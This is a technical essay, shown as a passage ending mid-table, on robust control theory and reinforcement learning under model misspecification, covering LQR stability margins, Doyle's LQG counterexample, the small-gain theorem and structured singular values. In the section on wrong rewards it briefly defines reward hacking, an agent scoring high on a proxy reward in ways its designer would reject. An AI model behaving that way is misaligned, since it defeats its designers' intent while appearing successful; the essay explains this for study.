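# What robust control theory teaches about training agents under model misspecification

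## Training an agent on a model known to be wrong

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines and processes whose mathematical models are wrong by a bounded amount. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Both are ways of choosing actions over time so that a changing system does what somebody wants, and in both the designer usually works from a model that is not quite right. For example, a simulated robot arm has less friction than the real one, or a score meant to capture helpful answers also goes up for flattering ones. Model misspecification is this mismatch between the model of the environment or score used in training and what holds in deployment.

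Control engineers have spent about half a century proving how much model error a controller can tolerate and working out what must be given up to achieve that tolerance. They usually define the set of possible errors and design for the worst one. It is less clear whether this method helps with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. The answer depends largely on details that are easiest to see in a system with a single number in it.

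### A system with one number

Take a chemical reactor, and let x(t) be the number of degrees by which it is above or below its target temperature at step t. Suppose the temperature follows the rule

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

The state x(t) is everything one needs to know about the system at step t, besides the action, to predict what it does next. The action u(t) is the heating or cooling applied at step t, and b measures how strongly it changes the temperature. The term w(t) is noise, such as small variations in the feedstock. The number a is how much of a deviation carries over to the next step. In a reactor where heat speeds up the reaction, a can exceed 1, so a small deviation grows unless the action corrects it.

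A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that turns observations into actions. The simplest policy for the reactor is u(t) = K x(t), where the gain K is a fixed number. If K is negative, the policy cools the reactor when it is too hot. This is feedback, or closed-loop control, because the action depends on the measured state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with open-loop control, a sequence of actions fixed beforehand without regard to the state.

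Substituting the policy into the rule gives x(t+1) = (a + bK) x(t) + w(t), so stability depends only on the factor a + bK. The controlled system is stable if the factor's absolute value is below 1. Without noise, a factor of 0.5 shrinks a deviation of 10 degrees to 5, then 2.5. A factor of 1.1 increases it to 11, then 12.1, and in the model it passes 1,000 degrees within fifty steps. Noise keeps a stable reactor from settling exactly on target, but the variance of x levels off at the variance of w divided by 1 − (a + bK)². In an unstable reactor, the variance of x grows without limit.

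When the state is a list of numbers, a and b become matrices A and B, and the condition is that every eigenvalue of A + BK has magnitude below 1. For nonlinear systems, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the policy runs. Finding one is hard, as Vernade and colleagues note, and there is no general method. For the reactor without noise, x² works.

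### Cost, reward and return

Many values of K make the reactor stable. To choose among them, the designer needs a measure of performance, and the classical choice is a quadratic cost, q x² + r u², summed over time. The weight q penalizes being off target, and r penalizes effort. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the optimal controller for a linear system with such a cost and a fully observed state. *The Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Recht, 2018) uses a quadrotor as an example, where q penalizes distance from the desired height and r penalizes propeller force, since too much force might drain the battery.

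Write θ for the pair (a, b) and C(K, θ) for the long-run average cost per step of running policy K on system θ. For the reactor, with a noise variance of 1, the formula is short:

C(K, θ) = (q + r K²) / (1 − (a + bK)²)

It holds when the system is stable; otherwise the cost is infinite. With matrices in place of numbers, the best K comes from solving the Riccati equation. In LQR, the lowest cost still to come, as a function of the state, is itself a Lyapunov function, so the policy that minimizes this cost also stabilizes the system. This argument applies only if the real system has the same A and B used in the calculation.

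Reinforcement learning uses a more general description, the Markov decision process. The next state comes from a probability distribution that depends only on the current state and action, and the dynamics need not be linear. At every step the agent receives a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

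An agent usually trains in a simulator, a program that computes the next state and reward from the current state and action. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes the standard procedure as a game. The player picks a policy, runs it for a fixed number of steps, observes the states, actions and rewards, and uses everything collected so far to pick a better policy. The aim is a high reward from few runs. Simulators are attractive largely because runs are quick and crashes do no damage, but training in one fits the policy to the simulator, including its errors.

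### Wrong dynamics and wrong reward

A designer can be wrong about how the environment responds to actions or about which outcomes are worth pursuing. If the dynamics are wrong, an action can lead to a different state than the model predicts. Suppose the reactor's true a is 1.05 and the designer estimates 0.95. At 0.95 deviations die out by themselves, so if the objective penalizes effort heavily enough, the best policy for the estimated system is to do almost nothing. Under that policy, the real reactor's temperature runs away, even though the estimate was only slightly off. Recht gives the matrix version, in which a fitted model misses an unstable mode and the controller computed from it doesn't account for the instability.

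When the reward is wrong, the environment behaves exactly as modelled, but the score doesn't match what the designer wants. Suppose the reactor's owner also cares about wear on the cooling valve, which depends on how abruptly u changes, but the cost q x² + r u² leaves this out. The policy can then be stable and optimal for the stated cost, and the model can predict every temperature accurately, while the valve wears out. Machine learning researchers call such a stated cost a proxy reward, meaning a reward used in training in place of the true one. They call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high proxy reward in ways its designer would reject.

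Control theorists have written much more about dynamics than about reward, partly because they can choose the reward. Recht observes that engineers typically receive the dynamics from the physical system but choose the cost function themselves. They make it quadratic largely for convenience and change it until the controller meets the specification. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping, and Recht does not regard it as cheating. But it relies on a person who can look at the resulting behaviour and tell whether it is good, and this check is weak for systems that act on millions of people. *What We've Learned to Control* (Recht, 2020) gives the example of internet companies' recommendation systems, which use past data to estimate which choice will score best and then make that choice. These systems earn a great deal of money, and many researchers hold that they also spread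 misinformation and polarization.

An error in the dynamics can be detected from the logs, at least in the states the system visits, because the temperature at the next step differs from the prediction by more than noise can explain. An error in the reward produces no such discrepancy, so finding it requires information about what the designer wanted, which further measurements of x can't provide. Most errors are clearly one kind or the other, though some, such as a miscalibrated camera that scores a robot's grasp, could be classified as either.

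### Three ways to use an uncertain model

Suppose the designer has data on the reactor and a best guess θ̂ for its parameters. The system with those parameters is the nominal model, the single best-guess model around which one measures errors. There are three standard ways to get from there to a policy, and all of them use the same cost C(K, θ):

- Certainty equivalence: choose K to minimize C(K, θ̂).
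- Domain randomization: choose K to minimize the mean of C(K, θ) over θ drawn from a distribution D.
- Robust control: choose K to minimize the maximum of C(K, θ) over θ in a set G.

Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exactly true. Domain randomization needs a distribution over possible systems, which *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) allows the designer to write by hand or learn from data. Robust control needs only an uncertainty set, the collection of models the designer treats as possible, without assigning them probabilities. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) describe one version of this set as natural. It contains every pair of matrices within a fixed distance of the estimated A and B, and statistical bounds on the estimation error determine the distances.

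A small calculation shows how the rules differ. Let b, q, r and the noise variance all equal 1, let the best guess for a be 1.0, and let the values 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 all be possible, with equal probability where a rule calls for probabilities. The formula for C(K, θ) then gives:

| Rule | Chosen K | Cost if a = 0.5 | Cost if a = 1.0 | Cost if a = 1.5 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.62 | 1.40 | 1.62 | 6.22 | 3.08 | 6.22 |
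| Domain randomization | −0.83 | 1.90 | 1.74 | 3.06 | 2.23 | 3.06 |
| Robust control | −1.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.44 | 2.67 |

Each rule necessarily does best on the quantity it minimizes, but the numbers depend heavily on which values of a the designer includes. If the highest were 1.7 instead of 1.5, the certainty-equivalent policy would be unstable there, and its worst and mean costs would both be infinite. With this cost, any policy that fails to stabilize a set of values with positive probability has an infinite mean, however well it does elsewhere. In a simulator whose runs end after a fixed number of steps, a failure usually has a finite cost, and good runs can outweigh it.

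In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a variant of the robust rule that minimizes the largest gap between the policy's cost on θ and the lowest cost any policy could reach on θ. They describe this formulation as nonstandard and use it because it simplifies the analysis. It can lead to a different policy, because a system that has a high cost under every policy counts for less. In the reactor example, K is about −0.79 instead of −1.00.

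In terms of rewards, the robust rule becomes a max-min objective, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case return over the uncertainty set. The members of this set can be environments, but they can also be reward functions consistent with what the designer has managed to specify. This makes the idea a candidate approach to alignment, though it is unclear whether anyone can write down such a set for human preferences.

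### From rockets to simulated robots

Optimal control developed in the 1950s and 1960s, largely around aircraft and rockets. In *Control*, a history of the field, Åström and Kumar (2014) trace it to Richard Bellman's dynamic programming at the RAND Corporation and Lev Pontryagin's maximum principle in Moscow. Rudolf Kalman completely solved the linear quadratic problem in 1960. When the model was good, the results could be striking. Arthur Bryson calculated that an aircraft could climb from sea level to 20 km in 332 seconds, and it took 330 in the flight test. By the mid-1960s, according to Recht, practitioners were using certainty equivalence to fly satellites.

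Problems arose when the models were less accurate. In the 1970s engineers were applying LQG, which extends LQR to cases where the controller must estimate the state from noisy measurements. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a design study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results. According to Safonov and Fan, attention shifted from optimality to robustness in 1975, at a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1978 John Doyle showed by a counterexample that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin for model error, and in 1981 George Zames laid the foundation for H-infinity control, which became the standard worst-case design method. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal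 control*, wrote that people commonly saw robust control as a reaction against optimal control, but that the distinction had almost disappeared because robust designers had adopted the optimizers' tools.

Reinforcement learning also grew out of dynamic programming, but its researchers worked mostly in simulators and judged methods by benchmark scores, while control engineers worked on physical plants and wanted proofs. Vernade and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in taste between the fields, including why control engineers tend to rank stability above optimality. The simulator became a practical problem once researchers wanted to use policies trained there on real robots. Fujinami and colleagues credit Josh Tobin and colleagues with introducing domain randomization for this purpose in 2017, and it has since become a dominant approach in robotics. Control theorists have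 now applied it to the linear quadratic problem. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) and *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) both study the averaged cost in that setting, where one can compare it directly with the worst case.

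## Stability margins and what a robustness guarantee says

A policy can be optimal for its model and still fail when the model is slightly wrong. Control engineers measure how close a policy is to failing with a stability margin, the size of the smallest model error of a given kind that makes the controlled system unstable. The simplest kind is an error in the loop gain, which is the size of the correction relative to the deviation that caused it. In the reactor, the loop gain is wrong if the cooling valve is weaker or stronger than the designer thought. The true b is then m times the b in the model, and the gain margin is the range of m around 1 in which the system stays stable.

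### What LQR tolerates

LQR has large gain margins, even though its cost function contains nothing about model error. The reason is easiest to see if the controller acts continuously instead of in steps, so that the temperature deviation follows dx/dt = ax + bu. The optimal policy turns this into dx/dt = (a − g)x, where

g = a + √(a² + b²q/r)

With a gain error, the equation becomes dx/dt = (a − mg)x, and the deviation shrinks as long as a − mg is negative. In a reactor that is unstable by itself, a is positive and g is more than twice a, so half the intended correction still makes the deviation shrink. A stronger correction makes it shrink faster. The system is therefore stable for every m of 1/2 or more.

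The same holds with any number of states and actions. Safonov and Fan credit the proof to a 1975 master's thesis by P. K. Wong, who showed that the system stays stable even if the gains of several control channels halve or grow without limit at the same time. A year later Safonov and Michael Athans extended the result to timing errors, showing that the correction to an oscillation can arrive up to 60 degrees (a sixth of a cycle) early or late in each channel.

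Both results follow from a single condition in MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026). The true response of the system is 1 + δ times the modelled response, where δ is a complex number that can vary with frequency. LQR keeps the system stable for every δ whose real part is at least −0.5. Halving the gain gives δ = −0.5, and a 60-degree phase shift gives a δ with the same real part. This guarantee requires that the weight matrices Q and R have only positive eigenvalues and that the cost contains no products of states and actions. With such products the guarantees are generally weaker, according to *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023).

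Aircraft designers still value this result. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR design with one based on backstepping, another design method, for suppressing an unwanted rolling oscillation. Both have equally large margins on the aircraft model studied, but a production design has to cover many flight conditions, and the LQR margins are proven for all of them. The LQR design also includes an observer, which estimates disturbances from the measurements. The guarantee still holds at the control inputs, but the observer puts an upper limit of 32 decibels, a factor of about 40, on the gain of the yaw-rate measurement.

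### Where the LQR guarantee stops

The guarantee covers errors at the point where the action enters the system, and an error in a is a different matter. In the continuous-time reactor, the true a must exceed the modelled one by less than √(a² + b²q/r). If effort is very expensive, q/r is close to zero and this limit shrinks to the absolute value of a. A controller for a barely stable reactor can then have an infinite gain margin and almost no tolerance for an error in a. This is how the designer who estimated 0.95 instead of 1.05 could lose control of the temperature. Zhang and Fu (1996), in *A revisit to the gain and phase margins of linear quadratic regulators*, give examples of LQR controllers with very small margins for changes in the uncontrolled plant, and caution engineers to interpret the guarantee carefully. (The plant is the system under control.)

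The LQR margins also require the controller to have access to the whole state. *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable Nonlinear Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1984) extends these margins to nonlinear systems with random disturbances, provided that the action enters the dynamics linearly and the cost penalizes it quadratically. The paper assumes that the controller measures every state variable exactly, and leaves noisy and partial measurements to future research.

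Acting in steps also weakens the guarantee. In the original reactor with a, b, q and r all equal to 1, the optimal K is −0.62, so a gain error changes the factor a + bK to 1 − 0.62m. The reactor becomes unstable when m passes about 3.2, because each correction then overshoots the target by more than the deviation it was correcting. Postlethwaite (2000) notes in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* that the margins approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate rises. At a fixed rate there may be hardly any margin. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-state system in which a gain increase of 2√σ destabilizes LQR, where σ is the weight on effort, so an increase of 2% is enough when σ = 0.0001.

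Discounting, which is standard in reinforcement learning, can make the optimal policy unstable even when the model is exact. An unstable system does most of its damage late, and a small discount factor gives that damage little weight. In a two-state example from *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025), the optimal policy is unstable for discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable for all others. Those values are far below the ones people normally use, and stability always returns once the factor is close enough to 1, but the example shows that an optimal policy isn't necessarily stable.

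### Doyle's counterexample

When a controller can't measure the whole state, LQG estimates it with a Kalman filter, a program that runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and uses the measurements to keep correcting the copy's state. The LQR policy then acts on the estimated state. This combination is optimal for the nominal model, and engineers can design the filter and the policy separately, but the guaranteed stability margins of LQR don't carry over to LQG.

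Doyle's 1978 counterexample ended that hope with a system of only two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

In matrix form, with semicolons between rows, A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0; 1] and C = [1 0]. The controller receives only y. The disturbance w has intensity σ and acts on both states at once, and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so Q = q[1 1; 1 1] and R = 1.

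The optimal controller applies u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark estimates. The filter corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the measurement error y − x̂₁. The two gains are

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the true effect of the action be m times what the filter expects. The plant and the filter have two states each, so stability depends on the roots of a polynomial of degree four. The system can be stable only if all the coefficients of this polynomial are positive. Its constant term is 1 + (1 − m)df, which is positive only if

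m < 1 + 1/(df)

Increasing q or σ brings this limit as close to 1 as one likes. The full stability test also gives a lower limit:

| q and σ (both) | df | Rise in gain that destabilizes | Fall in gain that destabilizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 149 | 0.67% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 10,408 | 0.0096% | 0.95% |

If the controller could measure both states, LQR would keep the same plant stable for every m above 2/f. Since f is at least 4, this threshold is never more than 1/2, in line with the LQR guarantee. The fragility therefore comes from the filter, which predicts the effect of each action with the wrong gain and passes the faulty prediction to the regulator. A large q makes the regulator more aggressive, and a large σ does the same to the filter. Engineers at the time often made both changes informally because they believed the changes improved a design.

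*At least it's an ethos?* (Recht, 2026) calls the LQR gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" for this reason. That seems fair for a robot that has to infer its state from a camera, but too harsh for a machine whose sensors measure its full state.

### Is the example contrived?

One can object that no sensible engineer would set up the problem this way. A single disturbance rarely pushes both states equally and at the same moment, and under that assumption no choice of q and σ raises the upper limit above 1.0625. If the disturbance instead enters only the second state, together with the action, and q stays at 1, the margins are still poor at σ = 1, from 0.91 to 1.08. But at σ = 10⁶ the system tolerates any m from 0.52 to 6.05, and at σ = 10¹² it tolerates 0.47 to about 167, which is nearly as good as LQR on this plant. On this view, poor margins result from poor weights, and LQG is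 safe if the engineer chooses reasonable ones.

The calculation is right, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. A σ of 10¹² represents fictitious noise that the designer adds to make the filter rely more on the measurements and less on the model, so the resulting controller is no longer optimal for the noise that actually occurs. Lee and colleagues make the same point about a discrete-time relative of Doyle's system, where fictitious noise restores robustness but raises the control cost once data are plentiful. The designer also has to know to check the margins, because the LQG cost doesn't show when they are too small.

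Lee and colleagues concede that their example is contrived and has no immediate physical application, but they say similar sensitivity occurs more generally in systems that respond strongly to inputs in some directions and weakly in others. The plant doesn't have to be unstable either, since they construct a variant that is stable without any control and becomes just as fragile.

Each detector at LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, uses more than 300 controllers to hold its optics in place, and these add noise that hides faint signals. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, used LQG to find the lowest noise that any controller could achieve for one mode of mirror alignment. The optimal solutions were at the edge of the stable region, where small changes in the instrument or the numerical calculation could make them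 unstable. MacMillan and McCuller therefore combined the LQG objective with a bound from H-infinity control to get acceptable margins. The controllers that engineers had designed by hand already had such margins. This gives the objection some support, because experienced engineers do avoid fragile designs, but fragility becomes a problem when an optimizer replaces them.

### Learning the same fragile policy

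Reinforcement learning is such an optimizer, and it can find Doyle's fragile controller without access to the system's equations. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) converted Doyle's system to discrete time with 0.1-second steps and set both q and σ to 1,000. The optimal LQG controller for this version is stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the nominal value. They then used gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points to search for a four-parameter policy. The best policy had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and was stable for gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109, so a valve 1.1% stronger than the simulated one would make it fail.

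The search used exact values of the reward and its gradient, which a real training run would estimate from simulations, so noisy training can't explain the fragility. It follows from the objective, because LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning with partial observations, and a learner that does well on the objective approaches the LQG solution. In a second experiment, on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, the policy class did not contain the optimal LQG controller, but some of the 25 learned policies still had margins of little more than 1%. The best tolerated changes of about 30%.

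In Doyle's example, training with larger random disturbances shrinks the policy's stability margins. A disturbance pushes the system from outside, whereas a gain error changes how the system responds to the policy's own actions, so training with disturbances doesn't prepare the policy for gain errors. Varying the gain itself did help. Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the action by a random factor during training, up to 40% above or below 1, a simple form of domain randomization. Larger variations gave larger margins but worse performance on the control objective.

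Fragile controllers also take more data to learn. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on a learned controller's excess cost (its cost above the optimum) after N recorded runs. The bound applies to any algorithm that turns the recordings into a stabilizing linear controller, so it still holds when the policy sees a longer history of observations. In their variant of Doyle's example, σ sets both the penalty on effort and the sensor noise, and the bound is proportional to 1/(Nσ^1.5). Making σ 100 times smaller multiplies the data needed for the same excess cost by 1,000, even though the sensor is more accurate.

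With enough data, certainty equivalence reaches the best possible rate, but this result depends on realizability, the assumption that the true system is among the models under consideration. When the model leaves out part of the dynamics, more data may not remove the error, so a designer with plentiful data may still need robust control.

### The small-gain theorem

Gain errors are only one kind of model error. A real valve may respond more slowly than its model predicts, and a robot arm may vibrate in ways the simulator leaves out. To cover such cases, control theorists treat the error as an unknown system, Δ, and assume only a bound on its size.

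The usual measure of size is the H-infinity norm. If the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency with a different amplitude and timing. The system's gain at that frequency is the output amplitude divided by the input amplitude, and the H-infinity norm is the largest gain over all frequencies. Engineers describe such a system by a transfer function, a formula in a variable s, and find the response at frequency ω by setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1. For the transfer function 5/(s + 2), the gain is 5/√(ω² + 4), which is largest at ω = 0, so the norm is 2.5. With several inputs and outputs, one also takes the maximum over all combinations of inputs.

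A norm-bounded uncertainty set consists of every system of the form

G(s)(1 + W(s)Δ(s)), with Δ stable and ‖Δ‖∞ < 1

Here G is the nominal model and ‖Δ‖∞ is the H-infinity norm of Δ. The designer chooses the weight W, which determines how large the relative error can be at each frequency. W is usually small at low frequencies, where models are accurate, and large at high ones. The set limits only the size of the error, so it includes delays, hidden vibrations and slow actuators, as long as the errors they cause are small enough.

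To find out whether a controller stabilizes every member of this set, separate the loop into the unknown part Δ and everything else, which is a known stable system M. Each feeds its output to the other. The small-gain theorem, as in the course slides NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), has two directions:

- If ‖M‖∞ ≤ 1/c, the loop is stable for every stable Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ < c.
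- If ‖M‖∞ > 1/c, there is a stable Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ < c that makes the loop unstable.

The stability margin for this kind of error is therefore exactly 1/‖M‖∞.

Intuitively, the first direction holds because a sine wave that travels once around the loop is multiplied by M(jω)Δ(jω), which has magnitude below 1 at every frequency, so the wave shrinks with each pass. The proof uses the Nyquist criterion, which determines stability from the curve that the loop's response traces in the complex plane as the frequency varies. When both parts are stable, the loop can be unstable only if this curve passes through or encircles a critical point at distance 1 from the origin. Here the curve lies strictly inside the unit circle, so it can do neither, and the loop is stable.

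The converse constructs the error that breaks the system. Take c = 1 and suppose that ‖M‖∞ is above 1:

1. Choose a frequency ω₀ at which the magnitude of M(jω₀) exceeds 1.
2. Let δ₀ = 1/M(jω₀), a complex number with magnitude below 1.
3. Build a stable system Δ whose response at ω₀ is δ₀ and whose gain is no larger than that at any other frequency. A constant gain followed by a suitable delay will do.
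4. At ω₀ the product MΔ now equals 1, so a sine wave returns exactly as it left and sustains itself forever.

In Doyle's example, M at frequency zero is df. The recipe gives a constant error of 1/(df), which is exactly the increase in gain that destabilizes the LQG controller. The NASA slides recommend putting the constructed Δ into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see what the failure would look like. A designer whose controller fails the test can also investigate whether that error could physically occur.

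### A slower and a faster controller

The same slides apply the theorem to the plant G = 5/(s + 2). The weight W = (s + 2)/(0.01s + 20) allows a relative error of 10% at low frequencies, which grows above 2 radians per second and reaches 100% at about 20 radians per second. For a controller K, the known part of the loop is M = −WT, where T = GK/(1 + GK). So K stabilizes the whole set if and only if it stabilizes G and ‖WT‖∞ is at most 1.

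The slower controller, K₁ = (4s + 7.59)/(3.32s), has a bandwidth of 6 radians per second, which roughly means it corrects deviations that vary more slowly than this. Its ‖WT‖∞ is 0.3, so the margin is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The loop would remain stable even if the errors were three times as large as the set allows.

The faster controller, K₂ = (19.02s + 180.4)/(3.32s), has a bandwidth of 30 radians per second. On the nominal model it is stable with a phase margin of 76 degrees, more than the 60 that LQR guarantees. But ‖WT‖∞ is 1.42, with the peak at 199 radians per second, and the construction produces the error

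Δ(s) = (−0.704s + 0.202)/(s + 0.288)

This error has a norm of 0.70, well inside the set, and makes the loop oscillate indefinitely at 199 radians per second. This happens despite the good phase margin because phase margin measures tolerance for a pure shift in timing, and Δ also changes the amplitude.

Whether K₂ is a bad controller depends on W. At 199 radians per second, W allows a relative error of almost 10, so the constructed Δ changes the plant's response by about seven times its nominal size. The nominal response at this frequency is tiny, so a small unmodelled vibration could plausibly exceed it. If the designer knew that no such vibration existed, a smaller W would be justified and K₂ might pass. For controllers like these two, ‖WT‖∞ is roughly the bandwidth divided by 20, so the set limits the bandwidth to about 20 radians per second, the frequency at which the model could be wrong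 by 100%.

With several control channels, a set of this kind also allows errors that leak from one channel into another. In the slides' simplified model of a spinning satellite, ‖T‖∞ is 10.05, so an error with a norm of just under 0.1 can make the system unstable. Doyle used this kind of system in the late 1970s to show that testing one loop at a time can miss such a weakness. When the designer knows where errors can occur, a structured set that admits only those errors gives a less pessimistic answer.

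### If the truth is in the set

A second set of lecture notes, MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), lays out the logic of such results in what it calls the zero exclusion principle. Leaving aside technical conditions, it has three premises:

1. The controller stabilizes the nominal model.
2. At every frequency, the relative error of the nominal model belongs to a specified set.
3. No error in that set puts the loop exactly on the boundary between stability and instability at any frequency.

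The controller therefore stabilizes the true system. If we gradually deform a stable nominal loop into the true one, it can become unstable only by crossing the boundary, which the third premise rules out.

The designer can check the first and third premises by calculation, because they concern only the model, the controller and the set. The second is a claim about the physical world, so calculations on the model cannot establish it. Every robustness guarantee has the form "if the true system is in the set, then the property holds." If the true system is outside the set, the theorem does not determine whether the property holds.

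The guarantee doesn't include a probability that the true system is in the set. A margin of 3.3 means that the errors in the set could grow by that factor before one of them caused instability. It doesn't mean that failure is 3.3 times less likely, or even that it is unlikely. A probability has to come from another source, such as the statistical bounds that Dean and colleagues use to state how often such a set will contain the true A and B. But that figure assumes that the system is linear, and the data enter the calculation only through that assumption.

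A robustness guarantee also covers only the property stated in the theorem. The small-gain theorem concerns stability, and a stable reactor can still spend hours far from its target temperature. The property can also be weaker than its name suggests. For systems with persistent noise, Tsitsiklis and Athans define stability as the absence of trajectories that go off to infinity. They point out that a trajectory can meet this definition and still be unbounded, because the definition requires only that the system keeps coming back.

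Engineers obtain evidence for the second premise by testing the physical system. They can drive a valve or a wing with sine waves, compare its response with the model's at each frequency, and choose W to cover the differences with some room to spare. Recht argues that real robustness comes more from engineering expertise, through years of simulation and pilot programmes, than from mathematical rigour. Expertise and rigour are compatible, because engineers can use a theorem to identify which errors would be dangerous and then test whether those errors occur.

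## What causes conservatism and how it can be reduced

A designer who doesn't know how wrong a model is can always make the uncertainty set larger. The set is then more likely to contain the true system, but the resulting controller usually performs worse on it. Conservatism is the performance lost on the true system by guarding against possibilities that do not occur. To measure it for the reactor, let K(G) be the robust policy for the uncertainty set G, and let θ* be the true system. The loss is

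C(K(G), θ*) − min C(K, θ*)

where the minimum is over all gains K. This compares the robust policy with the policy of a designer who knew the truth. Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2026), in *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, use the same measure under the name of regret.

In the earlier reactor example, a could be 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, and the robust rule chose K = −1.00. If the true a is 1.0, this policy's cost is 2.00 per step, which is 24% higher than the achievable 1.62. The excess is 135% if a is 0.5 and only 1% if a is 1.5, so it depends on the true value of a as well as on the set of possible values.

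Part of the loss comes from the width of the uncertainty set. If measurements narrow a down to between 0.9 and 1.1, the robust K is −0.70 and the loss at a = 1.0 falls to about 1%. Another part comes from the worst-case objective, which doesn't count losses in easy cases as long as the hardest case has a higher cost. Keeping the original three values of a but minimizing the largest loss instead of the largest cost gives K = −0.79 and a loss of 5% at a = 1.0.

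The remaining cost of 1.62 isn't conservatism, because even a designer who knows the value of *a* can't avoid it, since no policy can cancel noise before it occurs. Such performance limits are easy to mistake for excessive caution, and in some systems they are severe.

### Errors that couple channels

The structured singular value, written μ, gives the stability margin for a structured set, which contains only the errors that the designer considers possible. Doyle introduced it in 1982. At a single frequency, let M be the matrix that describes the known part of the loop. Then

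μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

and μ is zero if no such Δ exists. The size of a matrix is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The determinant is zero when some signal can travel around the loop and return unchanged. The stability margin is 1 divided by the largest μ over all frequencies.

If Δ can be any matrix, μ equals the largest singular value of M, and the small-gain theorem gives the margin. If the same unknown factor multiplies every channel, μ is the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue of M, which can be far smaller. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives a matrix with eigenvalues of 1/2 and a largest singular value of about 250. The margin is 2 for a common gain error and 0.004 for errors that can couple the channels.

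NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value* (2025) has an example small enough to check by hand. The plant has two inputs, v₁ and v₂, and two outputs:

dy₁/dt = v₁ + 10v₂

dy₂/dt = v₂

The second input strongly affects the first output, an effect engineers call crossfeed. The controller commands u₁ = −y₁ and u₂ = −y₂, and with perfect actuators the inputs equal the commands.

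Suppose first that each actuator has its own gain error, so that v₁ = f₁u₁ and v₂ = f₂u₂. Then y₂ decays at rate f₂ regardless of the first channel. Its effect on y₁ fades as it decays, and y₁ decays at rate f₁, so the system is stable for all positive f₁ and f₂. The disk margin measures how much combined gain and timing error a loop can tolerate. NASA reports a disk margin of 2 for each channel alone and 1.996 when both channels err at once. A disk margin of 2 is very large, because the loop stays stable under any phase shift of less than 90 degrees.

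Now suppose that a fraction ε of the first command leaks into the second actuator, so that v₂ = u₂ + εu₁. The stability of the loop then depends on the roots of

s² + (2 + 10ε)s + 1 = 0

At ε = −0.2, a leak of one fifth with its sign reversed, the middle term disappears and the system oscillates forever, even though the design's margins looked excellent. The plant amplifies the leak tenfold and returns it to the first output, which determines the first command. If every entry of Δ can be nonzero, the smallest destabilizing error has size 0.196. The disk margin is on a different scale. Measured the same way as 0.196, the margin for separate errors is 1, because the loop fails only when a channel stops passing any signal.

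Whether the true margin is 1 or 0.196 depends on the hardware. Two actuators with separate power supplies may have no way to influence each other, in which case designing for a leak between them wastes performance. If they share a hydraulic line, an uncertainty set that excludes such leaks overstates the margin.

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard (Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues, 2025, *Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements*), so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Software instead computes a lower and an upper bound. If errors stay within their own channels, changing the units of each channel changes M but not Δ, and the upper bound makes use of this. In the crossfeed example, a suitable choice of units makes the troublesome off-diagonal entry of M arbitrarily small, and the upper bound approaches the exact value. For small problems like these, the two bounds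 nearly coincide.

### A vibration at the wrong frequency

Structure also matters in a system with one channel. NASA's second example has a vibration at 13 radians per second that dies out very slowly because its damping ratio is 0.01. The frequency and damping could each be wrong by 20%. One controller has a bandwidth of about 1 radian per second and responds weakly to anything much faster, so it barely excites the vibration. The other is twice as fast and uses a notch filter, which removes frequencies near 13 radians per second from its commands.

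| | Slower controller | Faster controller with notch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tolerated gain factor | 5.54 | 2.31 |
| Phase margin | 55° | 65° |
| Tolerated error in the two parameters | 63% | 3.7% |

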